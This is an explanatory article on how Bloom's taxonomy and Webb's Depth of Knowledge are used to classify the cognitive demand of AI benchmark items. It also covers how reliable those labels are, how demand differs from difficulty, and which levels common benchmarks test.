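# Cognitive demand of questions in AI capability and safety benchmarks

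## What is the cognitive demand of a question, and how does it differ from difficulty?

The cognitive demand of a question is the kind and amount of mental work needed to answer it properly. Naming the capital of Peru requires recalling a fact, while deciding whether a witness's account fits the physical evidence requires much more work. Teachers and examiners developed ways to classify school and university test questions by cognitive demand, and researchers have recently applied the same classifications to AI benchmarks.

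A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An item is a single question or task that is scored separately, and an examinee is the person or model that answers it. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, in mathematics or programming for example, while safety benchmarks measure whether it behaves acceptably, such as when a user asks for help with something harmful. Developers of large language models (programs such as GPT-4 that produce text) publish benchmark scores with each new model, and *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) compares this practice to standardized testing.

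Benchmarks usually score a model by the share of items it gets right, so very different items count equally. *From Remembering to Metacognition* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several items from existing benchmarks. One requires knowing which of four vitamins supplies the coenzyme for a step in the breakdown of pyruvate. Another requires calculating a patient's body mass index from their height and weight. A third is about how many real solutions an equation has inside and outside a certain interval.

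### Bloom's taxonomy and its revision

The best-known scheme for telling such items apart is Bloom's taxonomy. Benjamin Bloom, then Associate Director of the Board of Examinations at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to share test items so that each could spend less effort on its annual examinations, and sharing required a common way to state what an item measured. In *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, Krathwohl (2002), who worked on both the original and the revision, recounts that Bloom's group of measurement specialists met about twice a year from 1949 and published the taxonomy in 1956. Its six categories, ordered from simple to complex, were Knowledge, Comprehension, Application, Analysis, Synthesis and Evaluation. The group assumed that these formed a cumulative hierarchy, in which a student had to master each category before the next. Educators soon used the taxonomy to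 audit curricula and tests, and almost every audit found a heavy emphasis on recall.

Anderson, Krathwohl and colleagues published a revision in 2001. They wanted to repair an oddity in the first category. A learning objective usually has a noun and a verb: in "remember the law of supply and demand", the noun phrase gives the content and the verb gives what the student does with it. The old Knowledge category mixed the two, since it listed kinds of content and also meant the act of recalling them. The revisers pulled them apart into two dimensions. The first has four types of knowledge:

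- factual knowledge, the terms and details of a subject;
- conceptual knowledge, how those elements hang together in classifications, principles and theories;
- procedural knowledge, how to do something, including when a given method is the right one;
- metacognitive knowledge, what a person knows about thinking in general and about their own thinking.

The second dimension consists of the six cognitive levels, which are now named with verbs. Synthesis became Create and moved to the top, above Evaluate. The table gives Krathwohl's definition of each level and an invented example question. All the questions are about Ohm's law (the voltage across a conductor equals the current times the resistance).

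| Cognitive level | What the examinee does | An item on Ohm's law |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieves knowledge from long-term memory | State the equation that links voltage, current and resistance. |
| Understand | Works out the meaning of a spoken, written or drawn message | Explain in your own words why the current falls if you raise the resistance and keep the voltage the same. |
| Apply | Carries out or uses a procedure in a given situation | A 12-volt battery feeds a 4-ohm resistor. How large is the current? |
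| Analyze | Splits material into parts and finds how they relate to each other and to the whole | A lamp draws 1 amp at 2 volts, 2 amps at 4 volts and 2.4 amps at 6 volts. Where does it depart from Ohm's law, and what about the lamp could explain this? |
| Evaluate | Judges by criteria and standards | One student tests a component once, at 5 volts; another takes ten readings from 1 to 10 volts. Both conclude that it obeys Ohm's law. Whose conclusion has better support? |
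| Create | Puts elements together into something new and coherent | Design a circuit that supplies a sensor with 3 volts from a 9-volt battery and draws no more than 10 milliamps. |

The Apply item needs one division (3 amps). The Analyze item needs the same division three times, which gives 2, 2 and 2.5 ohms. The solver must then notice, without a formula to follow, that the last value is different and connect it to a filament that heats up. The Create item has many right answers, such as a 1,200-ohm and a 600-ohm resistor in series, which work if the sensor draws almost no current.

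Each item is classified by both cognitive process and type of knowledge. Stating Ohm's law is Remember with conceptual knowledge, because the law is a principle, and computing the current is Apply with procedural knowledge. Some tasks fit more than one category. For example, a Minnesota school standard requires students to write compositions that analyze patterns and relationships of ideas. Krathwohl places it under both Analyze and Create, since students would have to analyze before they could write.

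The revisers also loosened the hierarchy. They still believed that the centre of each level is more complex than the centre of the level below, but they accepted that the levels overlap at the edges. Explaining, which belongs to Understand, can be harder mental work than executing a routine procedure, which belongs to Apply. In the Ohm's law items, for example, many people who can divide 12 by 4 would struggle to explain why the current falls.

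Critics think the loosening did not go far enough. In *The trouble with Bloom's taxonomy in an age of AI*, Zaphir and Hansen discuss the task "Define life", which looks like a simple Understand item, but a good answer has to address whether ecosystems or stars fit the definition and whether any definition could be complete. They conclude that thinking skills depend on one another rather than forming a hierarchy. The example shows that a short instruction can require a lot of work. It is weaker evidence against the taxonomy as a set of labels, because an annotator could label the same task Evaluate.

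Many authors reduce the six levels to two groups, lower-order and higher-order thinking, but they divide the levels in different places. Huber and Niklaus put Remember, Understand and Apply in the lower group. Krathwohl draws the important line right after Remember, and reports that educators usually count everything from Understand upwards among the most valuable outcomes of teaching. Calling a test "mostly lower-order" therefore means little unless the reader knows which split the author used.

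### Depth of Knowledge

Norman Webb developed the main alternative, Depth of Knowledge, in the late 1990s. It has four levels that rate how complex the thinking required by a task is. *An Inside Look at Webb's Depth of Knowledge* (Webb, 2023) describes them roughly as follows. Level 1 covers recalling facts and reproducing processes that students have been shown. Level 2 requires students to relate concepts to each other or use an underlying understanding of them. Level 3 involves abstract inference, non-routine problems or real argument, within one sitting. Level 4 is at least as complex as Level 3 and also requires repeated, reflective work over an extended time.

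Bloom's revised taxonomy and Webb's levels classify routine procedures differently. Computing the current from 12 volts and 4 ohms is Apply in Bloom's revised taxonomy, the third of six levels. Webb would put it at Level 1, the lowest, because the examinee follows a known procedure and either gets it right or doesn't. He gives adding two three-digit numbers by the standard method as a similar example.

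*Hess' Cognitive Rigor Matrix with Curricular Examples* (Hess, Carlock and colleagues, 2009) crosses Bloom's levels with Webb's and shows how far the two schemes diverge. Remember appears only at Webb's Level 1, and Evaluate only at Levels 3 and 4, but Understand, Apply, Analyze and Create each span Levels 1 to 4. Apply at Level 1 means solving a one-step problem, while at Level 4 it means choosing or devising an approach, among many alternatives, to a novel problem. Brainstorming ideas on a topic counts as Create, the top of Bloom's scale, but is still at Level 1. Neither label can be inferred from the other, because Bloom's level gives the kind of mental operation and Webb's gives how much thinking that operation involves in the task.

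Webb also warns against inferring a question's level from its verb. A widely copied chart, the "DOK wheel", assigns verbs to levels and puts "identify" at Level 1. That level fits identifying the circle among some shapes, but not using several sources of data to identify a strategy for improving school attendance. Verbs in the grid can mislead in the same way, since "evaluate an expression", in the arithmetical sense, is in the row for Understand rather than Evaluate.

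Webb also objects to depicting his levels as a staircase like Bloom's, because they describe tasks and don't imply an order of learning. For example, pupils often work with physical models of area before they learn the formula of length times width, even though working with the models is the more complex task.

### Demand and difficulty

Difficulty is how many people get an item wrong, so it always depends on the group of examinees. None of these labels measures it. Two invented items show how much an item's difficulty can differ from its cognitive demand.

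The question "In which year did Denmark and Sweden sign the Treaty of Roskilde?" (1658) requires only recall, the lowest cognitive level, but most people would presumably get it wrong. A second question is "Three flatmates find that their nut biscuits have vanished. Lena has been abroad all week, Omar is allergic to nuts, and Priya has crumbs on her sleeve. Who probably ate them?" The examinee has to separate several pieces of evidence and work out how each bears on the question, which is Analyze (a strict annotator might argue for Understand, where the revised taxonomy lists inferring). Nearly everybody would get it right. The first question would also be easy for historians of Scandinavia, though it would still require only recall.

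Webb also notes that although complex tasks tend to be difficult, many difficult tasks aren't complex. Producing the 37th digit of pi is very hard but involves no complexity. What a fossa eats is a simple question, but nobody can answer it without having had the chance to learn about fossas.

Test results from Scottish and English pupils support the distinction between demand and difficulty. In *The Demands of Examination Syllabuses and Question Papers*, Pollitt, Ahmed and Crisp (2007) compare two items from the Third International Mathematics and Science Study. One was the subtraction 6000 − 2369, with four answers to choose from, and the other asked pupils to write a fraction larger than 2/7. In Scotland, 75% of pupils got the subtraction right and 76% the fraction, so the items were about equally difficult there. In England, the figures were 59% and 79%. Because the items were identical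 in both countries, Pollitt, Ahmed and Crisp conclude that the demands were too and that only the difficulty differed, plausibly because English schools taught the material differently and at different times.

Under the definition that Pollitt and colleagues adopt, demands are the mental processes that a typical student is *assumed* to have to carry out, so they stay the same even if pupils who learned subtraction in another way take different mental steps. Experts judge demand from the task before anyone sits the test, whereas difficulty is measured from the results. A label of "Analyze" can therefore be wrong about a particular examinee. A pupil whose class went over the lamp readings yesterday may remember the answer, and so may a model whose training data contained the item.

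Scoring rules can affect a question's demand or only its difficulty. According to Pollitt and colleagues, a question is more demanding if examinees can't tell what kind of answer the examiners want, because working that out is part of the task. Strict marking makes a question more difficult without changing its demand. The same would be true of a benchmark that rejects a correct answer because of its format.

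Bramley (2016), in *Investigating experts' perceptions of examination question demand*, writes that demand does not yet seem to predict difficulty well outside some very restricted domains. One reason, offered by Pollitt and colleagues, is that small features of wording and presentation strongly influence whether people succeed, and affect different candidates in unpredictable ways. Bramley also distinguishes the difficulty that examinees actually show from the difficulty that a question writer intends and the difficulty that people perceive. This distinction is useful for AI benchmarks because their builders may call items "hard" in any of these senses.

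### Putting a number on difficulty

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of a group that fails it. Testing manuals often use "difficulty" for the share that answers correctly, so a high figure means an easy item. *Difficulty and Cognitive Complexity* (Brophy, 2018) uses this definition and calls an item easy if more than 70% of students answer correctly and hard if fewer than 40% do.

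A raw share depends on who happened to sit the test. Item response theory (IRT) tries to get around this with statistical models that estimate the ability of the examinees and the difficulty of the items together, from one table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, each examinee has one number for ability, each item has one number for difficulty, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

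The probability of success depends only on the gap between the examinee's ability and the item's difficulty. An examinee of ability 1 who meets an item of difficulty 0 has a gap of 1 and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The same examinee on an item of difficulty 2 has a gap of −1 and a probability of 0.27. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Many versions add a discrimination parameter, which multiplies the gap and sets how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker examinees. With a discrimination of 2, the 0.73 rises to 0.88 and the 0.27 falls to 0.12.

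The formula has no term for cognitive demand, so it does not distinguish between the question about the treaty date and a taxing piece of analysis if the two have the same difficulty.

It also assumes that each item has one difficulty for everybody, which the Scottish and English results call into question. Under that assumption, the distance between two items should be about the same in every group. A rough check is to treat each country as a single examinee and convert its success rates to the scale of the formula, where a probability P corresponds to a gap of ln(P/(1 − P)). The subtraction and the fraction then lie 0.05 apart in Scotland and 0.96 apart in England. A single pair of difficulties cannot fit both countries, even though their school systems are neighbours. Whether one scale can hold both people and language models is a harder question that needs its own evidence.

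### What an equal score can hide

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 50 testing recall and 50 testing analysis. One model gets 45 of the recall items and 25 of the analysis items right, and another gets 25 and 45. Both score 70%, so they would tie on a leaderboard, although the first is a much better choice for looking things up and the second for working through a case. The simplest IRT model would also give them the same ability estimate, because its estimates depend only on total scores when examinees answer the same items.

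Huber and Niklaus found something similar within a single model. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of many unlike subtasks. Some are as simple as counting the animals in a list, while another involves picking out the sarcastic statement. The model's average accuracy was about 0.89, but it was about 0.48 on classifying the errors in translated sentences. They argue that scores on such benchmarks should always be reported by subtask. That seems right, though the low score alone doesn't show that cognitive demand was the cause, since the subtask also requires knowledge of other languages.

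Pollitt and colleagues point out that statistics can show that two school grades are equally hard to achieve without showing that the students who earn them can do the same things. Scores on AI benchmarks rise quickly, and builders respond with harder items. Zhang and colleagues complain that most of these benchmarks, with Humanity's Last Exam as their main example, add harder tasks without any theory of what the tasks measure. A builder could lower every model's score by collecting facts as obscure as the year of the Treaty of Roskilde, but the benchmark would still test only recall.

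## How is a question assigned to a cognitive level, and how reliable is the label?

An annotator assigns a question to a cognitive level by judging what the question requires. The annotator can be a person, a language model or a smaller program trained for the purpose. No answer key exists for cognitive demand, so researchers mostly check labels by comparing the ones different annotators give.

### Human coders with a rubric

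Traditionally, two or more coders study a rubric that defines each level and gives sample questions. They practise on a few questions, then label the rest independently. Afterwards they count how often their labels match and discuss the mismatches until each question has one label.

Seto, Flanagan and colleagues followed most of these steps in *Automated Classification of Bloom's Taxonomy Levels for Japan's Information Technology Engineers Examinations* (2026). Two experts separately labelled 290 questions from a national qualification for IT staff, then discussed their disagreements. They assigned 91 questions to Remember, 112 to Understand, 75 to Apply and 12 to Analyze. They assigned none to Evaluate or Create, because the exam formats don't require either.

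Seto and colleagues did not calculate how often the experts agreed before discussion, which they list as a limitation. This matters because the final labels look the same whether both experts saw the answer at once or one gave in after a long argument.

The share of questions counted as lower-order also depends on where an author splits the levels. Seto and colleagues count Apply as higher-order, so 70% of their 290 questions are lower-order. Huber and Niklaus put Apply in the lower group, which would raise the share to 96%.

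### A language model with a prompt

Hand labelling is too slow for large benchmarks. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *RouterArena*, a benchmark for routers, which are programs that choose which language model should answer a query. They gathered about 62,000 queries from 23 datasets and wanted a final set that covered many subjects and cognitive levels. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to assign the levels.

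The published prompt names the revised Bloom's taxonomy and defines each level in one line. Analyze, for example, means breaking down information and examining its parts, relationships or underlying causes. The model also receives the question, any accompanying passage, the answer options, the correct answer, and the name and subject category of the source dataset. It must return one level and no explanation. The prompt ends with the instruction "If multiple levels might apply, choose the *highest* level required."

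Some rule of this kind is necessary because nearly every analysis question also requires remembering and understanding something, so an annotator who chose the lowest level involved would label almost everything Remember. But the instruction applies whenever a higher level *might* fit. Suppose an annotator is torn between Understand and Analyze on 30 questions out of 100, and experts would split those 30 evenly. Without the rule, the annotator's errors in both directions would roughly cancel out. With it, the annotator labels all 30 Analyze, and the benchmark seems to contain 15 more analysis questions than the experts would find.

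Lu and colleagues print one borderline example like this. The passage is "Political violence broke out in the nation", and the question is whether, as a result, many citizens relocated to the capitol or many took refuge in other territories. Most adults would choose the second option in a few seconds. The revised taxonomy places inferring under Understand, but the model labelled the item Analyze. The rule may have led to that label, or the name of the source dataset may have, since it contains "CausalReasoning" and was visible to the model. Lu and colleagues report no run without the rule, so the size of its effect is unknown.

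To check the model's labels, Lu and colleagues asked 18 student volunteers to label a sample of 450 queries under the same instructions. The volunteers chose the same level as the model for 54.9% of the queries, and a level at most one step away for 76.7%. That is about 247 exact matches, 98 queries on which the labels were one level apart, and 105 on which they were two or more levels apart. Slightly more than half of the disagreements were therefore between non-adjacent levels, although Lu and colleagues conclude that most were between adjacent ones.

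The mislabelled queries do little harm in this benchmark because Lu and colleagues use the levels only to get a varied set. They measure difficulty separately, by counting how many of 42 models answer each query correctly. However, the prompt blurs the distinction between level and difficulty by describing the task as classifying questions by "cognitive difficulty".

### When the model rates too high

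Language models can also be biased towards higher levels without any such rule. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) found this when they tried to label questions about biomedical images for *MicroVQA*, a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions on microscope images. Twelve biologists wrote the original questions, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. The questions require the examinee to interpret an image, propose a hypothesis to explain it, or suggest the next experiment. The team wanted to show that these questions demand more reasoning than those in earlier scientific benchmarks, so they had to assign levels to the questions in every benchmark they compared.

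Their first attempts to label questions with language models systematically overestimated the cognitive levels. They suggest the taxonomy is hard to apply in a specialised field, but they don't say how large the overestimate was. Long technical wording may also have made recall questions look like analysis questions.

Burgess and colleagues then had a physician-scientist trained in writing questions for medical board exams label 200 examples by hand. The examples came from MicroVQA, two other benchmarks (MicroBench and ScienceQA) and public multiple-choice questions. They used these labels to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, that is, to train it further. (The main text of the paper names GPT-4o instead.) They ran the resulting classifier on MicroVQA and several other benchmarks.

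The classifier put most MicroVQA questions at levels 3 and 4, Apply and Analyze. It put most questions in the other benchmarks with research-level or graduate-level material, such as MicroBench and OmniMedVQA, at levels 1 and 2, Remember and Understand. Many of these benchmarks reuse data made for image classification. The undergraduate questions in MMMU and MMMU-Pro and the school questions in ScienceQA had a distribution closer to MicroVQA's. This pattern supports treating cognitive demand as separate from difficulty, since the school questions required more reasoning than some graduate ones. Burgess and colleagues show the shares in a chart but give no percentages.

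The pattern's reliability depends on the classifier, and Burgess and colleagues report no accuracy for it. The 63% accuracy in their appendix is for a separate program that sorts models' mistakes into types. Without an accuracy figure for the classifier, we can't tell how much of the upward bias the 200 examples removed. Any remaining bias would leave the order of the benchmarks unchanged if it were equal across them, but would favour MicroVQA if it grew with the length or technicality of a question. The expert also worked alone, so the classifier learned one person's reading of the taxonomy.

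### Trained classifiers and new datasets

MicroVQA's classifier started from a large language model, but researchers have long trained much smaller programs to label questions. They collect questions that teachers have labelled, train the program on some of them and test it on the rest.

These programs learn from wording. *Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) describes a classifier that reached about 80% accuracy on held-back exam questions, and lists the words that most influenced its choices. "What", "who" and proper names pointed to Knowledge, the old name for Remember. "Compare", "difference" and "how" pointed to Analysis, and "why" and "justification" to Evaluation. Such cues work well on exams with formulaic wording. But the question of who ate the nut biscuits requires weighing several pieces of evidence, while its three names and the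 "who" that opens its last sentence would point to Knowledge. Webb's objection to verb charts therefore applies to these classifiers too.

Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, tested many kinds of classifier on 600 labelled sentences. BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classification, overfitted badly, meaning it learned the training sentences too closely to do well on others. The best large language models reached an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.73 with no labelled examples.

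The high scores in this literature usually come from testing on questions from the same collection as the training data. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, tested performance on other collections. They assembled five datasets totalling 4,179 labelled questions. People wrote the questions in four of them, which have 126 to 1,200 each, and a language model generated the 1,838 questions in the fifth. Some datasets used the 1956 levels, so Faraji and colleagues first converted all labels to the revised levels.

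They trained two programs on 80% of one dataset, then tested them on the other 20% and on the four remaining datasets, repeating this with each dataset as the source. The programs were BERT and a support vector machine, a classical method that here used word counts with extra weight on verbs. The researchers also tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini without training them on the task. The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each level, F1 combines how often a program is right when it assigns that level with the share of that level's questions it finds. The weighted score averages these results, giving common levels more weight.

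| Annotator | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.40 to 0.70 (average 0.51) |
| BERT | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.31 to 0.76 (average 0.55) |
| GPT-5, question only | no training | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | no training | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| GPT-5, with chosen examples and verbs from the tested dataset | 0.76 to 0.84 | not tested |

The trained programs lost about a third of their score when they moved to a new dataset. BERT did worst after training on the smallest dataset, with only about 100 questions to learn from; it then scored 0.31 to 0.46 on the other four. After training on the Sangodiah dataset, both programs did nearly as well on the 1,200 questions of the Gani dataset as on Sangodiah itself, but not the other way round. Faraji and colleagues suggest that Sangodiah already covers the kinds of questions that Gani contains.

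They read the losses as a sign that labels are subjective and depend on the teacher and the course. That is probably part of the reason, but a program that relies on cue words would also fail on a dataset with different wording, even if all the teachers agreed about the levels. The GPT-5 results somewhat favour this simpler explanation. If the five sets of labels reflected very different ideas of Bloom's levels, a model that received only the question should match some of them well and others badly, but GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all five. However, its training data may have included some of the older datasets, which would inflate its scores.

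The best GPT-5 figures, up to 0.84, don't test transfer, because the prompts used examples and verbs that experts had chosen from the dataset under test to represent it. Faraji and colleagues also write that the models classified all the questions in each dataset, and they don't mention leaving out those used as examples. With ten examples per level, these would make up 60 of the 126 questions in the smallest dataset. The gain still shows that a model can adapt to a particular teacher's use of the levels if it sees samples. Faraji and colleagues built a tool on this principle, in which instructors supply their own examples.

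On the Japanese IT exams, Seto and colleagues obtained similar results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' labels on 58.6% of the questions from a prompt alone, and on 68.9% after seeing two examples per level. The best result, 71.0%, came from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that each took a different approach to the question and then debated. Most errors confused Remember with Understand. When Seto and colleagues merged the four levels into two groups, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 87.9%, but labeling every question lower-order would give 70%.

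### Correcting agreement for chance

That 70% illustrates a general problem with raw agreement. Two annotators who both label most questions Remember will often match even if neither of them reads the questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of matching labels, and P_e is the share that would match by chance if each annotator assigned levels at random but used each level as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. In *LearnOpt* (2026), which uses a different set of categories for exam questions, two small language models agreed on 50 of 74 questions (67.6%), but kappa was only 0.51, which implies a chance rate of about 34%. The models agreed well on questions built around elimination or negation, which an annotator can recognise from the format. They disagreed over whether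 a question required applying a principle, combining two concepts or using a formula, because one solution can involve all three.

The few figures for agreement between human annotators vary a lot. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a benchmark on public policy, annotators who worked independently on 600 items reached a kappa above 0.80 on Bloom levels. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), three human experts who sorted students' questions to a chatbot reached only 0.47 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Researchers commonly call values between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate. The experts sorted questions by type rather than by Bloom level, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the second shows that expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

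Eleven language models labelled the same student questions, and their agreement with each other, 0.53, was slightly higher than the experts'. This doesn't make their labels better, because models that all overrate biomedical questions would agree perfectly on labels that are too high. In the Japanese study, the three copies of Claude had an agreement rate of 80.7%, but their final labels matched the experts' only 71.0% of the time.

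Plain kappa treats all mismatches alike, so Remember against Understand costs as much as Remember against Create. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In its linear form, it compares how far apart the labels are on average with how far apart they would be by chance:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed distance) / (average distance expected by chance)

Two labels at the same level have distance 0, labels at neighbouring levels have distance 1, and so on. A common variant squares the distances, so a difference of three levels counts nine times as much as a difference of one.

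Counting two labels as agreeing when they are within one level gives credit for near misses, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement, which can be high. If two annotators pick among six levels at random, there are 36 equally likely pairs of labels. The labels are the same in 6 pairs and one level apart in 10, so the annotators agree within one level 44% of the time (16 of 36). If both pick at random from only three neighbouring levels, the labels are the same in 3 of 9 pairs and one level apart in 4, so agreement within one level rises to 78% (7 of 9).

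The volunteers in the RouterArena study agreed with the model within one level on 76.7% of queries. How good that is depends on how the labels were spread over the levels, which Lu and colleagues don't publish. The table gives chance rates and both kappas for their counts under four assumptions about the spread, all of which have the model using each level as often as the volunteers did.

| Spread of the labels | Same level by chance | Within one level by chance | Kappa | Weighted kappa (linear) |
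|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over six levels | 17% | 44% | 0.46 | at most 0.65 |
| Evenly over four neighbouring levels | 25% | 63% | 0.40 | at most 0.45 |
| Evenly over three neighbouring levels | 33% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| As in the Japanese IT exams | 32% | 78% | 0.34 | at most 0.26 |

Plain kappa stays between 0.32 and 0.46 in all four cases, while weighted kappa ranges from respectable to poor. Lu and colleagues tried to balance the levels, so the upper rows probably fit their data better. The last row uses the proportions Seto and colleagues found in real exams, so a chance rate of 78% is realistic. A study that reports only agreement within one level therefore gives little evidence of the quality of its labels.

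Even moderate agreement can be enough to estimate roughly what share of a large benchmark's questions require analysis. Many individual labels may be wrong, but if the errors fall in both directions, they partly cancel out. *LearnOpt* defends its aggregate results with a similar argument. The argument fails if the errors mostly go one way, as they did in Burgess and colleagues' first attempts.

### Do the levels form a hierarchy?

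Weighted kappa, agreement within one level and the highest-level rule all assume that the levels have an order, and the first two also assume that the steps between levels are comparable. But the revised taxonomy loosened that order and swapped the top two levels. Under the highest-level rule, a task to design an experiment and judge it against a rival design would be labelled Evaluation in the old order and Create in the new one.

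If cognitive levels form a strict hierarchy, anyone who can analyze some material can also remember, understand and apply it. Labelling studies don't test this directly, but they provide some evidence about the weaker idea that the levels lie along one line. If they do, and annotators only misjudge a question's position on it, most disagreements should be between adjacent levels. In the RouterArena sample, slightly more than half of the disagreements were two or more levels apart. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because careless labelling by volunteers could produce the same result.

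The Japanese exams have four grades, from basic literacy to specialist, and the proportions of questions at each cognitive level barely changed between them. Analyze made up 2% of the questions in the lowest grade and 6% in the highest, and Remember made up 32% and 26%. Seto and colleagues suggest that the higher grades are harder because they require more specialised knowledge. However, they left out the long written questions in those grades, which might involve more analysis. The result concerns how examiners make tests harder, so it doesn't rule out an order among the levels within a single topic.

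Defenders of the taxonomy can reply that the levels remain useful as categories even if they form no hierarchy. For example, knowing that 60% of a benchmark's questions test recall is informative whether or not recall is the lowest level. *PolicyLLM* treats the levels as unordered categories when it measures agreement, using unweighted kappa. Without an order, however, an average level or a rule to choose the highest level has no clear meaning. Some researchers avoid this problem by rating each question on several separate scales.

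### The same question can require different work

The other objection is that a question's demand depends on who answers it, as with the pupil who remembers the lamp readings from yesterday's lesson. Teachers can allow for this because they know what they taught. Faraji and colleagues likewise write that a question's level may change with the instructor's goals and the course content.

Pollitt and colleagues' appeal to a typical student answers the objection for schools but works poorly for language models, because an annotator rarely knows what a model saw in training, and a model may have read far more than any student. A rubric can at least state its assumption, for example that the examinee knows the subject but has never seen the question. Benchmark builders then have to make that assumption true. Burgess and colleagues used only unpublished images or images from open-access work published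 after January 2024. They also placed canary strings in the data, unique pieces of text that help reveal whether a model has trained on it. These precautions weaken over time because developers can train newer models on anything published since.

A model can also skip the intended work on a question it has never seen. Burgess and colleagues first had a language model turn the biologists' questions into multiple-choice form in the usual way. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 88.5% of these correctly with the images and 82.4% without them. One question asked what had caused "eye-ball" shaped features in an electron microscope image of a mouse neuron. GPT-4o never saw the image, which a biologist would have had to interpret, but it chose the right answer, ice contamination, by recalling which artefacts are common and eliminating the other options.

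Burgess and colleagues then built a program that rewrote the questions and wrong options, trying to stop models from answering without the image. Gemini's score fell to 51.1% with the images, but it was still 47.2% without them and 36.8% when the model saw only the answer options. Random guessing would give 22.0%. They argue that a lucky guess doesn't change what a question requires. In their example, a model may guess that the grass in a photograph is green, but someone who wants to be sure still has to look.

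That reply is a sound defence of the label, because cognitive demand concerns the work needed to answer *properly*. But a high score on questions labelled Analyze doesn't establish that a model analyzed anything. A benchmark builder who wants to claim that it did also has to test the model with the image, or the question itself, removed.

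## Which cognitive levels do common capability benchmarks test?

Two teams have used Bloom's revised taxonomy to classify common capability benchmarks, and their main results conflict. Huber and Niklaus found that most tasks test Apply or Analyze and only one tests Remember. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most benchmarks concentrate on Remember and Understand. Both teams found almost nothing that tests Create or metacognitive knowledge.

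### Labels for whole tasks

Huber and Niklaus wanted to know what developers test when they release a model. They chose benchmarks from the technical reports of six models released in 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Claude 3 and Grok-2. If a benchmark consisted of separate subtasks, they counted each subtask as a task, which gave them 43 tasks. BIG-Bench Hard supplied 27 of these. AGIEval, a collection of exam questions from sources such as American law school and Chinese university admission tests, supplied nine. The other seven are whole benchmarks:

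- GSM8K, school maths problems told as short stories;
- MATH, a set of harder maths problems;
- GPQA, graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry;
- HumanEval, which asks for a short program that does what a description says;
- DROP, questions about a paragraph of text;
- Winogrande, sentences with a gap that common sense should fill;
- ARC-Challenge, school science questions. (The appendix confuses it with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that shares its initials.)

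Two people with expertise in computer science but no training in teaching labelled every task independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They differed mostly on reading tasks that also need some reasoning. Huber and Niklaus don't report how often the two agreed before the discussion. They also had four language models label 20 items from each task and kept each model's most frequent label. The table counts the labels listed in their appendix.

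| Cognitive level | People | Claude 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Understand | 11 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Apply | 15 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Analyze | 16 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 15 |
| Evaluate | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Create | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Weighted kappa between the people and the models averaged about 0.63, ranging from 0.51 for Claude 3 to 0.69 for GPT-4. Annotators agreed more on the overall distribution of levels than on the labels for individual tasks. Each put 11 to 13 of the 43 tasks at Remember or Understand, and 26 to 31 at Apply or Analyze.

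The finding that people put no tasks at Evaluate is less secure, because all four models put at least one there. GPT-4 put six there, including one that asks whether a conclusion follows logically from some statements. That task fits Krathwohl's definition of Evaluate, so the people's label of Analyze is debatable. But some of the models' labels are plainly wrong. Claude 3 labeled as Create three tasks that only ask where objects end up after a series of swaps.

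The classification of the single Remember task, counting the animals (or other things) in a list, is doubtful too. The examinee has to know that a frog is an animal, but the task is mostly counting, and the list is in the question. By Krathwohl's definition of Remember, the 43 tasks may therefore include no test of recall. Huber and Niklaus point out that recall tasks would be easy to write, for example by asking for the capital of a country.

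The labels for type of knowledge are much less reliable. The human raters called 20 tasks conceptual, 14 procedural and 9 factual, but their agreement with the models was low, with an average weighted kappa of about 0.3. The raters labelled no task metacognitive, while GPT-4 gave that label to six, including one on spotting sarcasm. Huber and Niklaus reject those six labels because an examinee can solve all the tasks without reflecting on its own thinking. To test metacognition, they suggest asking a model to predict how well it will do on a task before giving it the task.

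As a third kind of annotator, Huber and Niklaus trained a small language model on 21,380 learning objectives with known levels. It reached an F1 of 0.92 on objectives it had not seen, but its agreement with the other annotators' labels for the benchmark tasks never rose above 0.04. It matched the people on only 11 of the 43 tasks and labeled a task about reading a table of penguins as Create. Huber and Niklaus blame the training data, since a learning objective describes an ability in the abstract while a benchmark task is a concrete problem. Faraji and colleagues also found that classifiers performed worse when moved to a different set of questions, but the drop here was nearly total.

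### Labels for single items

Zhang and colleagues labelled individual items instead of tasks. Their 23 benchmarks contain about 247,000 items and fall into five groups: mathematics, code, professional exams, broad knowledge and commonsense reasoning. The smallest is AIME, with 90 competition maths problems, and the largest is Xiezhi, a test of specialist knowledge with 54,530 items.

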